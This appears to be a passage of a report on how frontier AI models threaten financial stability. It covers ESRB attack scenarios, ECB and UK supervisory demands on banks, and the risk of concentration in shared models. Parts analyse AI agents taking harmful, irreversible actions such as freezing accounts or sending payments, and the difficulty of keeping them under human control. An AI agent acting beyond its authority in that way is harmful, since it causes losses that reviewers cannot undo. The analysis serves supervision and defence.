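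Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, took a similar view on 16 November, saying that AI could favour attackers at least in the short run because financial firms may face higher costs and tighter constraints when they use it for defence (Bentzien, *Vujcic*, Dow Jones). Wendelborn's *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (2026), which the ECB published the same day, covers the balance between attack and defence in more depth. It concludes that even banks with strong security are at risk, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026). A year earlier, the ECB had worried about AI mainly because of high share prices.

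### Three scenarios

The ESRB's note ends with three hypothetical scenarios for how the danger might unfold, in order of severity. The ESRB does not estimate their likelihood or present them as forecasts or a complete list.

In the mildest scenario, criminals seeking money use capable models to attack small and medium-sized banks, investment firms and companies that hold crypto-assets, choosing those with weak security. Several crypto firms go bankrupt. The authorities put only one bank into resolution, the official procedure for dealing with a failing bank. The payment system keeps working throughout. But customers of smaller banks move their deposits to larger ones, rating agencies downgrade the smaller banks, and borrowing becomes more expensive for them. The sector becomes more concentrated, although no large bank is attacked.

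In the next story, a few powerful states keep the best models to themselves and use them to spy on large EU banks and financial authorities, including central banks. Within three months, their intelligence services have hidden access to most of these institutions. Some banks notice oddities in their systems but dismiss them as noise. Nothing stops working, so a supervisor that watches for outages would see nothing wrong. Foreign competitors use the stolen information to win contracts and anticipate EU banks' strategies, and over the years those banks lose business.

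In the worst scenario, a hostile state gains a working copy of a model. European intelligence learns of this but wrongly expects attacks on defence companies, energy and water. The state instead attacks payment, clearing and settlement systems. It fears that others will soon have the model, so it strikes early with whatever access it has. It also spreads false information to frighten the public, and leaks the model to criminals and activists so that they join the attack. Backup arrangements cannot absorb so many simultaneous failures, and the damage to the financial sector is severe and lasting.

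These stories make the ESRB's reasoning easier to check, because each depends on particular things going wrong. The third needs one attacker to get into several well-guarded systems, keep that access hidden and use it everywhere at once. A model may make the break-ins easier, but the timing and secrecy would still be difficult. The first needs only ordinary criminals to attack poorly defended firms and frightened depositors to withdraw their money.

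In all three scenarios, EU institutions lack comparable models for their own defence. This assumption reflects the ESRB's concern about unequal access, and it makes the scenarios bleaker than they would be if defenders had the same tools.

### Banks that use models themselves

Harm can also begin with a bank's own use of AI. On 18 November 2026, the ECB published a study of this, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026). The study draws on recent surveys, evidence from banks and investment funds, and new research, according to *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (EconoTimes, 2026).

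About 20% of EU enterprises used at least one AI technology in 2025, about 6.5 percentage points more than in 2024. American surveys show more use in finance, information technology and professional services than in manufacturing. Banks and asset managers increasingly use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management. The study also cites Anthropic's index of how people use Claude.ai, in which automation rose from 27% of task-oriented interactions in January 2025 to 39% in August.

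These figures show that adoption is growing but are little help in judging how much banks rely on frontier models. A firm counts as a user whether it has one chatbot or has rebuilt its lending around AI. Claude.ai users come from every industry, so the increase in automation may not apply to banks. The surveys also use different definitions and questions, and the study cautions against comparing them directly. One of the study's main requests is for better data on AI use.

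### When an AI agent makes a mistake

A chatbot's wrong answer to a bank employee does little harm if the employee checks it, but an AI agent with authority to act might wrongly send a payment, block an account or change a credit limit before anyone checks.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two economists in the Federal Reserve system, adapts a formula that banks use to estimate their expected loss on a loan. The bank multiplies the probability that the borrower defaults by the share of the debt it would then lose and by the amount outstanding. For an AI agent, Nagaraj and Lee multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by its "blast radius", meaning how much the agent can affect.

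Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each month that an agent misreads a rule and wrongly freezes every account it can reach. If it can reach a million accounts and each costs €50 to put right, the expected harm is only €50,000 a month (0.001 × €50 × 1,000,000), but in a month when the error happens, the bank has a million angry customers and a bill for €50 million. Limiting the agent to 10,000 accounts would cut that bill to €500,000, even if the bank cannot make the agent any more accurate.

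Some actions, such as settling a payment, are irreversible. Nagaraj and Lee prove that detecting harm from such actions afterwards cannot replace preventing it. They assume that review cannot intercept the action, which is true of an agent that sends payments instantly. A bank can instead hold large payments until a person approves them, which slows those payments but allows the person to stop a harmful one before it becomes final.

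### Many banks, one model

Nagaraj and Lee's more important argument for supervisors is that when agents run on the same model, banks lose part of the protection they normally get from errors averaging out, however many agents there are. That protection depends on one lender's mistake falling in a month when others are doing fine.

Suppose a hundred banks each use an agent that has a 1% chance of a serious fault in any month. If the banks use unrelated models, about one bank a month has a fault, rising to an average of between four and five in the worst 1% of months. If they all use the same model and the fault is in the model, 99 months in 100 pass without a fault, and in the other month all hundred banks have the fault at once. The average is still one bank a month. Examining a single bank would not distinguish the two cases, because its risk is 1% in both.

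In the paper, faults can also pass from one agent to another. If each faulty agent affects more than one other on average, the fault can keep spreading. Separating groups of agents, or making them different enough that the same exploit doesn't work on all of them, changes how far the fault spreads, but the risk from the shared model itself falls only if banks prevent the fault or depend less on one model. Agents may also copy each other. If they do so more under stress, they can all go wrong together even if nothing has happened to the model.

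Shared models also attract attackers, because a method that works against one user works against all of them. Each bank has too little reason to spend on prevention, because part of the benefit goes to other banks. Economists use the same argument to justify regulating pollution.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that supervisors need to limit dependence on any single model in advance, since monitoring alone cannot remove the danger. Their paper is preliminary, gives only their own views and uses illustrative numbers. They show what follows if banks share a model and its faults affect all of them, but the analysis cannot establish how often that would happen, or whether banks that spread their work over several weaker models would make more mistakes overall. They leave fitting the theory to real data as an open problem.

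### Similar models in markets

AI models could also cause herding in markets. If many funds use models that read the same news in the same way, they may all try to sell the same bonds at once. The price falls, other models treat the fall as a reason to sell, and it falls further. *The rise of artificial intelligence*, an earlier ECB article (Leitner, Singh and colleagues, 2024), raised the possibility of more herding, along with the risk of relying on a few suppliers. In Milan in November 2026, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr repeated the concern about herding, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka piyasaları sarsabilir! ECB ve Fed'den kritik uyarı*. He added that self-learning algorithms might manipulate markets, and he wanted protection against hidden collusion between them.

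But AI systems don't necessarily behave alike. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated two kinds. One used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The other used large language models, the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT, which reason from the context they are given. The Q-learning programs coordinated well but were prone to behaviour like a bank run, in which each investor withdraws for fear that others will. The language models were less prone to runs, but their behaviour varied and was hard to predict.

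The effect of AI on herding depends on the type of system, so the common assumption that more AI means more herding is too simple. A market full of language models might be less likely to herd than one full of simpler algorithms. Unpredictable behaviour is still a problem for supervisors, who test the financial system by asking what firms would do under stress. These results come from simulations, and real traders also have risk limits, managers and different clients.

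### When the provider disappears

Banks could also all lose access to a working model at once because of an outage, a court order, a safety problem or a government decision. The ESRB recorded one such case, in which Anthropic cited US export controls and suspended all customers' access to the affected models. This effectively halted the early-access programme for Mythos Preview.

Banks that used the model only to look for flaws could go back to their older tools, but a bank that relied on a model to screen payments for fraud would have to delay payments or let them through with weaker checks. If several large banks faced this choice at the same time, customers would notice the delays or fraudsters would find the weaker checks.

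The ECB's study found that banks can share this risk even when they use the technology for different tasks. One bank may use a developer's model for credit scoring while another uses it for fraud detection. Neither would appear to be copying the other, but both would lose those functions at the same time if the model became unavailable. A backup helps only if it is ready to run, which means paying for a second model or keeping staff who remember how to do the work without AI.

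### Harm through borrowers

Banks can lose money because of AI they don't use. If a borrower's competitors adopt AI and take its customers, the borrower may stop repaying its loans. This is an ordinary credit risk and would happen more slowly than a cyber attack, but it could affect many borrowers in the same industry.

The ECB's study tries to measure it with a model that reads descriptions of what companies do. As Portfolio's *Figyelmeztet az EKB* (2026) explains, the indicator estimates how much AI could improve a company's work and products, and separately how much it could threaten demand for them, their price or the company's place in the market. In a global sample:

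- 60% of companies were below average on both benefits and risks
- 20% had above-average benefits and below-average risks
- 19% were above average on both
- less than 0.5% had above-average risks and below-average benefits

More than one company in 200 could lose from AI, despite the last figure, because the 19% with high benefits and high risks may include many losers, depending on how quickly they adapt. The classifications are estimates of exposure, not records of profits or losses. Finance and information technology score highly on both benefits and risks, so a bank that lends heavily to software companies might come under pressure at the same time as its borrowers.

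### Electricity, telecommunications and the cloud

An attack on another industry could also stop banks from serving their customers. A bank's computers need electricity, its branches and cash machines need telecommunications, and many of its programs run in cloud companies' data centres. Participants at a workshop held by OSFI, Canada's bank supervisor, treated weaknesses in the shared infrastructure that finance depends on as a separate source of risk, alongside AI use by financial firms and by others whose actions affect those firms.

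Suppose attackers use a model to shut down a regional electricity network for two days without attacking any bank. The banks' data centres switch to generators and keep accurate records. But shops can't run their card terminals, customers can't charge their phones, and cash machines stop working. The mobile network also fails when its masts run out of battery power. Every bank in the region might pass a test of its own security and still be unable to provide payment services.

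Power and telephone companies in turn depend on banks to pay staff and suppliers, so a long payments failure could slow their repairs. The ESRB mentions strong links between finance and other sectors as one reason an attack could cause wider fragility, but it does not explain how a power failure would affect banks.

AI adds another layer of dependence, because AI developers themselves rely on cloud providers. A bank may sign contracts with two developers so that it can switch if one fails. But if both run their models in the same company's data centres, a single failure there could disable the main model and the backup together. The bank might not be able to tell from its contracts that the two developers share a provider.

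## Formal demands on banks in the euro area

On 7 July 2026, the day the ESRB published its warning, the ECB gave the largest euro-area banks until 31 October to write plans for defending themselves against AI-enabled attacks. Claudia Buch, chair of the ECB's supervisory board, signed the letter to the banks' chief executives, titled *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026).

The letter went to the 110 banks that the ECB supervises directly, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΚΤ καλεί τις τράπεζες να ενισχύσουν την κυβερνοανθεκτικότητά τους* (2026). They include the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley, according to Pape's *ECB tells banks* (2026). The ECB had met banks in the spring to hear their views and chose a more prescriptive approach than other major central banks, according to CNA's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*.

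### Why the ECB starts with the banks

Buch writes that a bank's management is primarily responsible for responding. In her view, the new models make existing risks arrive faster and on a larger scale rather than creating entirely new ones. She expects this to last and not to depend on any single tool. On 1 December she told the European Parliament that the steps banks need to take to improve their security had not really changed, although attacks had become noticeably faster and more intense over the past year (Canepa and Lauer, *EZB-Aufseherin Buch warnt vor späteren Folgen des Iran-Kriegs für Banken*, 2026).

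If she is right, a bank can do most of the necessary work without reading a system card. Taking a forgotten server off the internet protects the bank against both Mythos Preview and later models. When OpenAI announced in September that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level for hacking, banks halfway through writing their plans had little reason to start again.

The letter's reading list fits this view. No AI developer wrote any of its thirteen entries. Most come from cybersecurity agencies in Europe, Singapore, Canada and Australia, and the others are guidance from British financial authorities and the information-sharing body that banks run.

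The ECB wanted each plan to set out concrete measures, with resources, responsible people and dates. Supervisors can check these commitments far more easily than a bank's assurance that it takes security seriously. For example, if a bank has promised to replace an old payment server by March, an examiner can ask in April whether it has.

The argument is weaker on how much a bank should do. Whether a bank needs to install a critical patch within six hours or six days depends on how quickly attackers can write an exploit, which depends on what the AI models can do. Buch sets no target in the letter, so each bank has to make its own estimate from what developers and security agencies choose to publish.

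### What the plans had to cover

The ECB asked for information on six areas. The first four are short-term, and the last two are structural changes that take longer. The ECB lists specific actions within each area, but only asks banks to consider them.

The letter cites DORA as a whole, not individual articles, so the last column of the table lists the DORA duties that most closely match each area.

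| Area | What the ECB suggests | Closest duty under DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed systems | List all technology, including suppliers' software and open-source components; protect internet-facing systems first | Keep an inventory of systems and the business functions they support |
| Patching | Scan for the most important flaws first; prepare for more patches, more often | Have documented policies for patches; test and approve changes |
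| Detection | Watch access logs and network traffic more closely | Detect unusual activity promptly |
| Governance and suppliers | Check whether budgets and staff are sufficient; find out whether suppliers are ready for faster patching | Management approves and reviews the budget; the firm stays responsible for services it outsources |
| Internal defences | Assume that intruders will get in; divide networks into separate parts; replace or shield old systems | Build networks that the firm can quickly cut apart; assess old systems every year |
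| Recovery and information sharing | Rehearse fast, large attacks and the loss of a cloud provider; exchange information about threats | Keep and test backups and continuity plans; firms may share information about threats |

The list is sensible but mostly conventional, and much of it could have been written in 2020. This is consistent with Buch's claim that the necessary work has not changed. The newer parts concern volume and speed. Banks should have enough staff to handle more patches, and their rehearsals should include attackers who use several unknown flaws at once.

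Two items go beyond computer security. Banks should update their risk limits to reflect their own use of frontier models and their indirect exposure to them. They could also consider whether the new threats should affect their lending decisions, presumably because a company crippled by an attack may not repay.

More than 90% of the banks the ECB supervises use AI tools and 85% use generative AI, according to its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026). The ECB did not ask banks to say which models they use, what tasks they use them for or what they would do if a model became unavailable. A plan could therefore cover all six areas well without showing whether the bank shares a model with its competitors.

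### Relief and comparison

To free up staff, the ECB moved the deadline for its annual IT Risk Questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027. It also said it would consider adjusting inspections case by case, and possibly banks' work on earlier recommendations, especially where these had little to do with the six areas but occupied the same specialists.

Despite this leniency, Buch tells banks to deal without delay with security weaknesses that inspectors and the ECB's 2024 cyber stress test have already found. In that test, banks had to show how they would recover from a successful attack.

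Postponing the questionnaire means the ECB waits five months longer for regular information on technology risk at every large bank. The banks' plans are only a partial substitute, because the letter sets the topics they must cover but does not require common figures. If two banks both promise to patch faster, the ECB cannot tell from those promises whether either bank currently takes three days or three weeks.

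Each bank sends its plan to its Joint Supervisory Team, the group of ECB and national officials responsible for supervising it. The team discusses the plan with the bank and monitors progress. The ECB then compares all the plans in what it calls a horizontal analysis, looking for trends, difficulties and areas for improvement. It has promised to share the conclusions with the banks and may hold workshops.

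The comparison could also show the ECB things no single bank can see, such as how many banks are waiting for the same supplier to fix its software. The ECB has not committed to mapping shared suppliers this way, and it can do so only if the plans are detailed enough.

### How binding the letter is

Lawyers and officials describe the letter's force differently. *ECB Requires Significant Institutions To Address AI-enabled Cybersecurity Threats* (Mondaq, 2026), a law firm's note, describes the plan as a requirement and the letter as a material escalation. The ESRB, in a text that Malta's financial regulator published as *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System* (MFSA), refers to "supervisory expectations". Buch writes that the ECB "is calling on" banks to act and that they "should" submit a plan. She mentions no penalties, and InfoCom reported that the ECB had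 not planned any.

The binding rules are in DORA, an EU regulation that has applied since January 2025. It binds firms directly, without the need for national laws. A firm's management is ultimately responsible for technology risk. Besides the duties in the table, firms must report major technology incidents to their supervisor and test the systems behind critical services at least once a year. Supervisors also require selected firms, generally larger ones, to have testers attack their live systems at least every three years.

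None of these duties is specific to AI, and DORA does not require a plan of this kind. The ECB is in effect telling banks how it now expects them to meet general duties they already have. Campagne (2026) concludes in *The ECB and ESRB's wake-up call* that banks can no longer treat frontier AI purely as a question of whether their own models work properly and treat customers fairly.

A bank that ignored the letter might not breach any particular article of DORA, but if it also lacked a working patching policy, it would be breaking the law and the ECB could act. In its account of the 2025 annual review, the ECB said it had used legally binding measures against severe weaknesses found in inspections and horizontal analyses, and was ready to take enforcement action where banks had left problems unresolved for a long time. InfoCom notes that the ECB can also use the new plans for targeted action.

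This gives banks mixed incentives. A candid plan shows the ECB where a bank is weak, and the ECB may later order the bank to fix something it would have preferred to leave for a few years. A vague plan carries less risk of that. The supervisory teams know their banks well and will catch some omissions, but probably not all.

### Insurers, investment firms and smaller banks

Most financial firms in the EU, including insurers and many savings banks, did not receive the letter. They had much the same duties under DORA but no ECB deadline. The missing deadline matters because the mildest of the ESRB's three scenarios begins with attacks on small and medium-sized firms.

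National authorities supervise these firms, and three EU agencies, together called the European Supervisory Authorities, coordinate them:

- the European Banking Authority (EBA)
- the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority
- the European Securities and Markets Authority

The agencies draft the detailed standards that go with DORA, which covers about twenty kinds of financial firm, from insurers and stock exchanges to payment companies and crypto-asset businesses. Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026) reports that the agencies and the European Commission have also published on AI-powered threats. The agencies' remit lets them set common expectations for firms that the ECB does not supervise. But they normally cannot order an individual insurer or bank to submit a plan, so a demand like the ECB's would have to come from national supervisors.

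In its note, the law firm says it is reasonable to assume that BaFin in Germany and its counterparts elsewhere will place comparable obligations on the firms they supervise. It adds that BaFin has already assigned more resources to cyber risk. The firm's lawyers advise such companies, and they made this forecast soon after the letter came out.

According to Cyprus Mail's *Banks face growing cyber risks as AI and financial links raise concerns* (2026), the EBA's autumn risk report named cyber risk and data security among banks' leading operational concerns and warned about shared technology suppliers, as the ESRB had. The EBA also found that financial institutions were already using AI, including frontier models, to look for weaknesses in their own systems. It thinks the benefits depend on good governance and human oversight.

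### Since the deadline

By 1 December 2026 the ECB had published no findings from the plans. It had not disclosed how many banks met the deadline or how good the plans were, and it had not announced any inspections or further letters as a result.

The ECB has published only a description of work in progress. In its overview for a meeting with euro-area finance ministers on 9 November, it wrote that it was assessing the plans to identify areas for improvement and would share feedback on good practices with the industry. Buch repeated this to the European Parliament three weeks later. A month is not long to read some 110 plans, but banks needed to start on the short-term measures before they knew what the ECB thought of them.

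The ECB's annual review of 108 banks, published on 19 November, found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters poor supervisory scores (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). This indirectly supports Buch's insistence on fixing old problems first. It also suggests that banks' main difficulty is not a lack of advice, which makes it less certain that another plan will help. Deficiencies can range from an incomplete list of servers to a payment system that nobody can restore, so the 92% figure does not measure how many banks an attacker could bring down.

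The review also shows that the ECB used its formal powers in 2026 to impose new qualitative measures, which are instructions to fix particular weaknesses, on 78 banks (Becker 2026, in *EZB*). About 33% of the measures concerned credit risk and only 12% operational risk, the category that normally includes technology. The number of new measures fell by about half from the previous year, as the ECB gave priority to the most serious problems. The share for operational risk may be low because many banks are still working through older orders about their technology, or because the ECB wanted to see the plans first.

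Buch asked banks to respond to the threat by investing enough in the security of their operations. The ECB did not use higher capital requirements to address it. Its overall requirement and guidance for banks' highest-quality capital rose only from 11.2% of risk-weighted assets in 2026 to 11.3% for 2027, according to Teleborsa's *Banche, BCE mantiene stabili i requisiti patrimoniali per il 2027* (2026).

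Follow-up will probably come through ordinary supervision. According to newmoney's *Τα 6 μέτωπα που ανοίγει ο SSM*, one of the ECB's two priorities for 2027 to 2029 is resilience to technology risk, which covers cybersecurity, dependence on suppliers and cloud providers, and the safe use of AI.

### Developers and other suppliers

The ECB asks nothing of AI developers in the letter. It supervises banks, so it could hardly have set Anthropic a deadline, but it could have asked banks what they needed to know from developers. The closest it comes to addressing this is saying that it promotes international coordination through the G7, the FSB and the Basel Committee, which sets global standards for bank supervision.

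The ECB says banks remain "fully accountable" for the risks of any service they outsource. A bank therefore can't blame its cloud provider, but being accountable doesn't give it control over how fast the provider works. Buch told the European Parliament that about 40% of the disruptions firms report under DORA involve outside providers, according to Politis' *ΕΚΤ*.

The ECB suggests that banks require faster patching in their contracts with suppliers. A large bank can probably get such a clause from a small software company, but a regional bank is unlikely to get one from Microsoft. The volunteers who maintain open-source software usually have no contract with any bank. DORA's direct oversight covers only critical third parties.

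The ECB also encourages banks to defend themselves with AI tools, provided they assess the risks first and keep people in charge. When the ECB sent the letter, euro-area banks had no access to Mythos, so they had to plan these defences around weaker models.

### The cost for smaller banks

If national supervisors copy the ECB's demands, small banks will have to spend a larger share of their budgets on security, because much of its cost does not shrink with the bank. For example, keeping one analyst watching a bank's systems at all 168 hours of the week takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about six allowing for holidays and illness. If each costs €100,000 a year, the bank spends €600,000. That is 0.003% of annual costs for a bank that spends €20 billion a year and 3% for one that spends €20 million, not counting the cost of replacing old systems.

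Firms apply DORA's rules in proportion to their size and risk. Certain small firms, such as some investment firms, have a reduced set of duties, but an ordinary small bank generally does not qualify for the reduced set.

Many small banks share the cost. Germany's savings banks, for instance, use a common IT company, which can afford the six analysts and far more. But relying on one company creates concentration risk. National supervisors might learn more from one good plan by such a company than from several hundred plans by its client banks.

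The ECB has not responded to this objection at length, since its letter is for large banks. In July it promised to share its conclusions with those banks. By November it was writing about sharing good practices with "the industry", which would help smaller banks if that term includes them.

### Patching quickly without causing outages

Faster patching can take systems down, as in the earlier example with 100 patches a week. In the annex to its letter, the ECB recommends procedures that allow rapid repairs "while maintaining operational stability". It advises banks to start with internet-facing systems, then the cloud and their own data centres, with a particular focus on critical internal systems. It also wants them to hire enough people for the extra work and to practise restoring systems after a failure.

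This is reasonable advice, but it does not help when a bank must urgently patch a critical system and has no time to test the patch properly. DORA requires banks to test changes in a controlled way, and the ECB has not waived that duty. The letter also does not say how much testing a bank may skip in an emergency, or whether examiners would judge an outage from a hurried patch more leniently than a break-in through an unpatched flaw.

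## Lighter guidance in Britain, the United States and Asia-Pacific

On 7 July 2026, the day the ECB set its deadline, officials at two other central banks favoured a lighter approach. Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey called the ECB's warning "sensible" but said his own approach was "not about issuing edicts", according to Reuters' *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences as peers take lighter approach* (2026). He wanted banks and authorities to meet and share what they knew about weaknesses in the system. In a separate speech, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued for "a lighter supervisory and regulatory touch" on lower-risk uses of AI.

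Bailey was talking about attacks on banks, while Bowman was mostly concerned with letting banks innovate. But both seem to believe that existing rules on security and risk management cover most of the issues frontier AI raises. On this view, supervisors should explain how those rules apply and question banks directly before demanding anything new.

### The case against new demands

Rules take a long time to write, and the threat changes in the meantime, so a rule aimed at one threat might be out of date before it takes effect. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* focused mainly on concerns about models that find and exploit software flaws. The November 2026 edition added concerns about more sophisticated AI agents, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and the difficulty of controlling groups of agents.

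Banks also differ in how quickly they can patch safely. Suppose a supervisor required every bank to install critical patches within 48 hours. A bank that runs on modern cloud software might test a patch in an afternoon, but one whose accounts run on a forty-year-old program might need a week. The second bank would have to break the rule or skip the tests and risk an outage. A ten-day limit would give it enough time but would also let the first bank delay patches it could install sooner. Through guidance, the supervisor can instead ask each bank to patch as fast as it safely can.

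Formal demands also take up the time of the people who do the repairs, as the ECB acknowledged when it postponed its annual questionnaire. The hypothetical bank in the earlier patching example could test 40 patches a week. If ten specialists do that work and two spend six weeks writing a plan for the supervisor, the bank tests 48 fewer patches (2 specialists × 4 patches a week × 6 weeks), a little more than one week's output. That loss is small if the plan leads the bank to fix something important, but harder to justify when several authorities each want a different plan.

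Heavy supervisory process could slow defence too. Supervisors in Britain and the United States are asking banks to use frontier AI to find flaws and speed up patching, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story. If a bank needed a supervisor's approval for each new tool, attackers might be using a better model by the time it was approved.

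Bailey's approach also depends on banks being candid. A bank that expects every admission to lead to an order will admit less, which was one of the weaknesses of the ECB's plans. Informal talks reduce this problem but do not remove it, because the bank's supervisor still takes part in them.

### Britain's joint statement

Britain's main text on the subject is a short statement that the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, published on 15 May 2026. The three bodies wrote that current frontier models could already hack better than a skilled practitioner, and do it faster, at greater scale and at lower cost. They gave no test results to support this. They expected firms that had neglected basic security to become increasingly exposed.

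The authorities want firms to take active steps in five areas:

- **Governance:** boards should understand the risks well enough to direct spending, including on systems that their makers no longer support, and consider whether the firm has suitable insurance
- **Flaws:** firms should rank and fix them faster, more often and in larger numbers, with automation where appropriate
- **Suppliers:** firms should know which outside software and services they use, including open-source components, and be ready to deal with many flaws in them at once
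- **Protection:** firms should limit what an attacker's model could reach, and consider automated and AI-enabled defences
- **Recovery:** firms should be able to respond to disruption and recover from it quickly

This is close to the ECB's list, so a bank that had done everything in one would have little left to do for the other. Unlike the ECB, the British authorities did not ask banks to submit a plan and set no deadline. They added that the statement was "not intended to introduce new expectations".

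Law firms advised their clients not to be too reassured by that note. Baker McKenzie read the statement as a clear signal of how the FCA would interpret existing rules, and expected supervisors to judge firms' controls against a more demanding threat. It also said the authorities had not made clear whether every financial firm should consider AI-enabled defences or only those already using frontier AI. It advised firms to record the reasons for their decision either way.

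### The industry's own guidance

The authorities referred firms to the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), in which financial firms and public authorities jointly prepare for disruption. CMORG had brought firms, authorities and the National Cyber Security Centre together in May to discuss the new models. In early June it published guidance that compiled existing commentary from industry and public bodies, according to FIN's *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026).

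CMORG was more specific about speed than the ECB or the British authorities. It indicated that firms may need to fix flaws in days rather than weeks, and in some cases in hours, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026). CMORG also advises firms to weigh faster patching against the risk of interrupting services. It describes the guidance as a baseline and expects to revise it as the technology develops.

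An industry group can give specific guidance more easily than a supervisor because its mistakes are easier to correct. If "hours" proves unrealistic for most banks, CMORG can change the text in its next edition, whereas a supervisor that put the same timescale in a rule would have to enforce it or grant exceptions. But banks don't have to follow CMORG's timescale, and those that patch most slowly have the most reason to call it unrealistic.

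### What the Bank of England added in July

The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which oversees the stability of the financial system, strongly endorsed the joint statement in July. The committee thought the size of the danger would depend heavily on how quickly and thoroughly firms responded. It told them to stop treating frontier AI as a minor extension of the existing threat and to plan for a lasting increase in patches. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, concluded from the report that firms might have less time to deal with flaws.

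The committee also raised three questions for the authorities. First, it asked whether firms' ability to recover was still good enough. Second, it asked how resilient technology suppliers should be, which led it to stress the importance of putting Britain's regime for critical third parties into practice. Third, it asked whether the industry should collaborate more, for instance by sharing information and preparing joint recovery options for services that customers depend on.

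It gave two examples of recovery measures that authorities might expect for the most important systems. One is a "bare metal rebuild", in which a bank reinstalls everything on empty machines in an isolated environment. The other is a stand-in facility that provides a minimum level of service while the main system is down.

Ordinary backups may not be enough against an attacker who stays hidden for a long time. If the attacker has had access for three months and the bank keeps its backups for only two, every backup is compromised, and restoring the service from any of them would let the attacker back in. Rebuilding from clean software avoids this, but people familiar with supervisors' thinking told Reuters that building and maintaining such arrangements was expensive.

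The Bank acknowledged that smaller firms may have simpler systems, but said many also have fewer security staff, less expertise and less money to pay for faster fixes. It suggested practical help, such as shared defences and free tools from the National Cyber Security Centre. It also welcomed work by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, on a national defence capability that would use advanced AI. Unlike statements or deadlines, these ideas address the fixed costs that make security so expensive for a small bank.

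### From advice to draft guidance

Reuters' sources said that by the autumn British supervisors were encouraging the largest banks to examine bare metal recovery, but intended to work with the industry rather than introduce new requirements. On 19 November the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the FCA proposed guidance on cyber risk for the financial sector. Under the proposal, firms should be ready to reinstall their most important systems from nothing, in case an attacker has tampered with the backups, according to The Paypers' *FCA, BoE, and PRA issue cyber resilience guidance*. In July the Bank had raised this only as a question.

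FCA chief executive Nikhil Rathi defended the choice of guidance, saying "Our response shouldn't always be more rules," according to LBC's *Financial regulators clarify cyber resilience expectations as threats grow*. He added that firms had asked for clarity about what good resilience looks like. The FCA received 38 reports of cyber incidents in October, the second-highest monthly number in five years.

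The guidance would apply to banks, insurers, market infrastructure and other firms under the FCA's operational resilience rules, but not to British branches of overseas firms. Firms would use the National Cyber Security Centre's Cyber Assessment Framework, a set of outcomes and indicators for judging how mature their defences are. That would give supervisors a common standard, which the May statement did not provide.

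The proposals contain no new rules, but the regulators expect them to prompt firms to review their arrangements and fix gaps, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Regulators Sharpen Expectations For Firms On Cyber Risk And Resilience* (2026). PRA chief executive Katharine Braddick said on the eve of publication that the PRA would give operational and cyber resilience materially greater weight in its supervision.

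The law firm A&O Shearman points out that the regulators intend to use the final guidance when they enforce existing rules. Britain also holds named senior managers personally responsible for taking reasonable steps to control their part of a business. In one earlier case, the PRA found that a manager had failed to take such steps because he relied on a supplier's confirmations that were partly statements of intent. A British technology chief may therefore face more personal risk from "non-binding" guidance than a euro-area counterpart faces from a letter with a deadline. The regulators say they judge such decisions by the circumstances at the time, but A&O Shearman's lawyers note that anyone reviewing a decision later already knows that something failed.

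Under the draft guidance, boards would also have to review specific information, including the backlog of unpatched flaws. The guidance calls for clear authority to make decisions during an incident, even when the facts are incomplete. A bank would need to decide in advance who can disconnect the payment system outside working hours, since an attack by AI agents could be over before the board meets.

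The part most directly about AI has the least force. It is a separate set of "effective practices" for managing cyber risks linked to AI, which the regulators published alongside the draft. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) reports that the practices are non-binding and outside the consultation. Regulators can therefore update them easily when a new model appears, but supervisors have less to rely on if a bank ignores them.

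### Binding rules behind the guidance

British supervisors also have stronger tools than guidance. In March 2026 they published rules requiring firms to report serious cyber and operational incidents through a single portal and to provide structured information about the outside suppliers they depend on. Mondaq's *Cyber resilience in financial services* argues that the authorities have not yet used all their powers and will probably use more of them.

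The FCA is not asking for more powers over AI for now. Rathi told a parliamentary committee on 13 October that his priority was to make full use of its existing ones, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. Reports of near misses are particularly useful because they can reveal a weakness before anyone loses money. For example, a bank might stop an AI agent just before it sends a batch of payments twice. If five banks report the same mistake by agents built on the same model, the FCA could warn other banks.

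The FCA has also published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice from its work with firms. Its advice includes stress-testing AI systems and planning for their failure.

In a survey published by the Bank and the FCA on 26 October, 86% of 196 firms said they used AI. Of the 105 that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The results cover only the firms that took part, but they suggest that many British firms already have agents and closely limit what they do.

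Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, doubts that existing rules will suffice once that changes. According to Hedgeweek, she has said that agents might need dedicated regulation because it may become harder to keep people in continuous control of them. This is a serious objection from within an institution that otherwise favours a light touch, and it is strongest for payments. The Bank notes that AI systems can give different answers to the same request, while payment systems need predictable and legally certain results. If an agent pays the wrong person, somebody has to decide whether the customer authorised the payment and who bears the loss. Existing law may not answer those questions, even if supervisors explain it well.

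### What American supervisors ask

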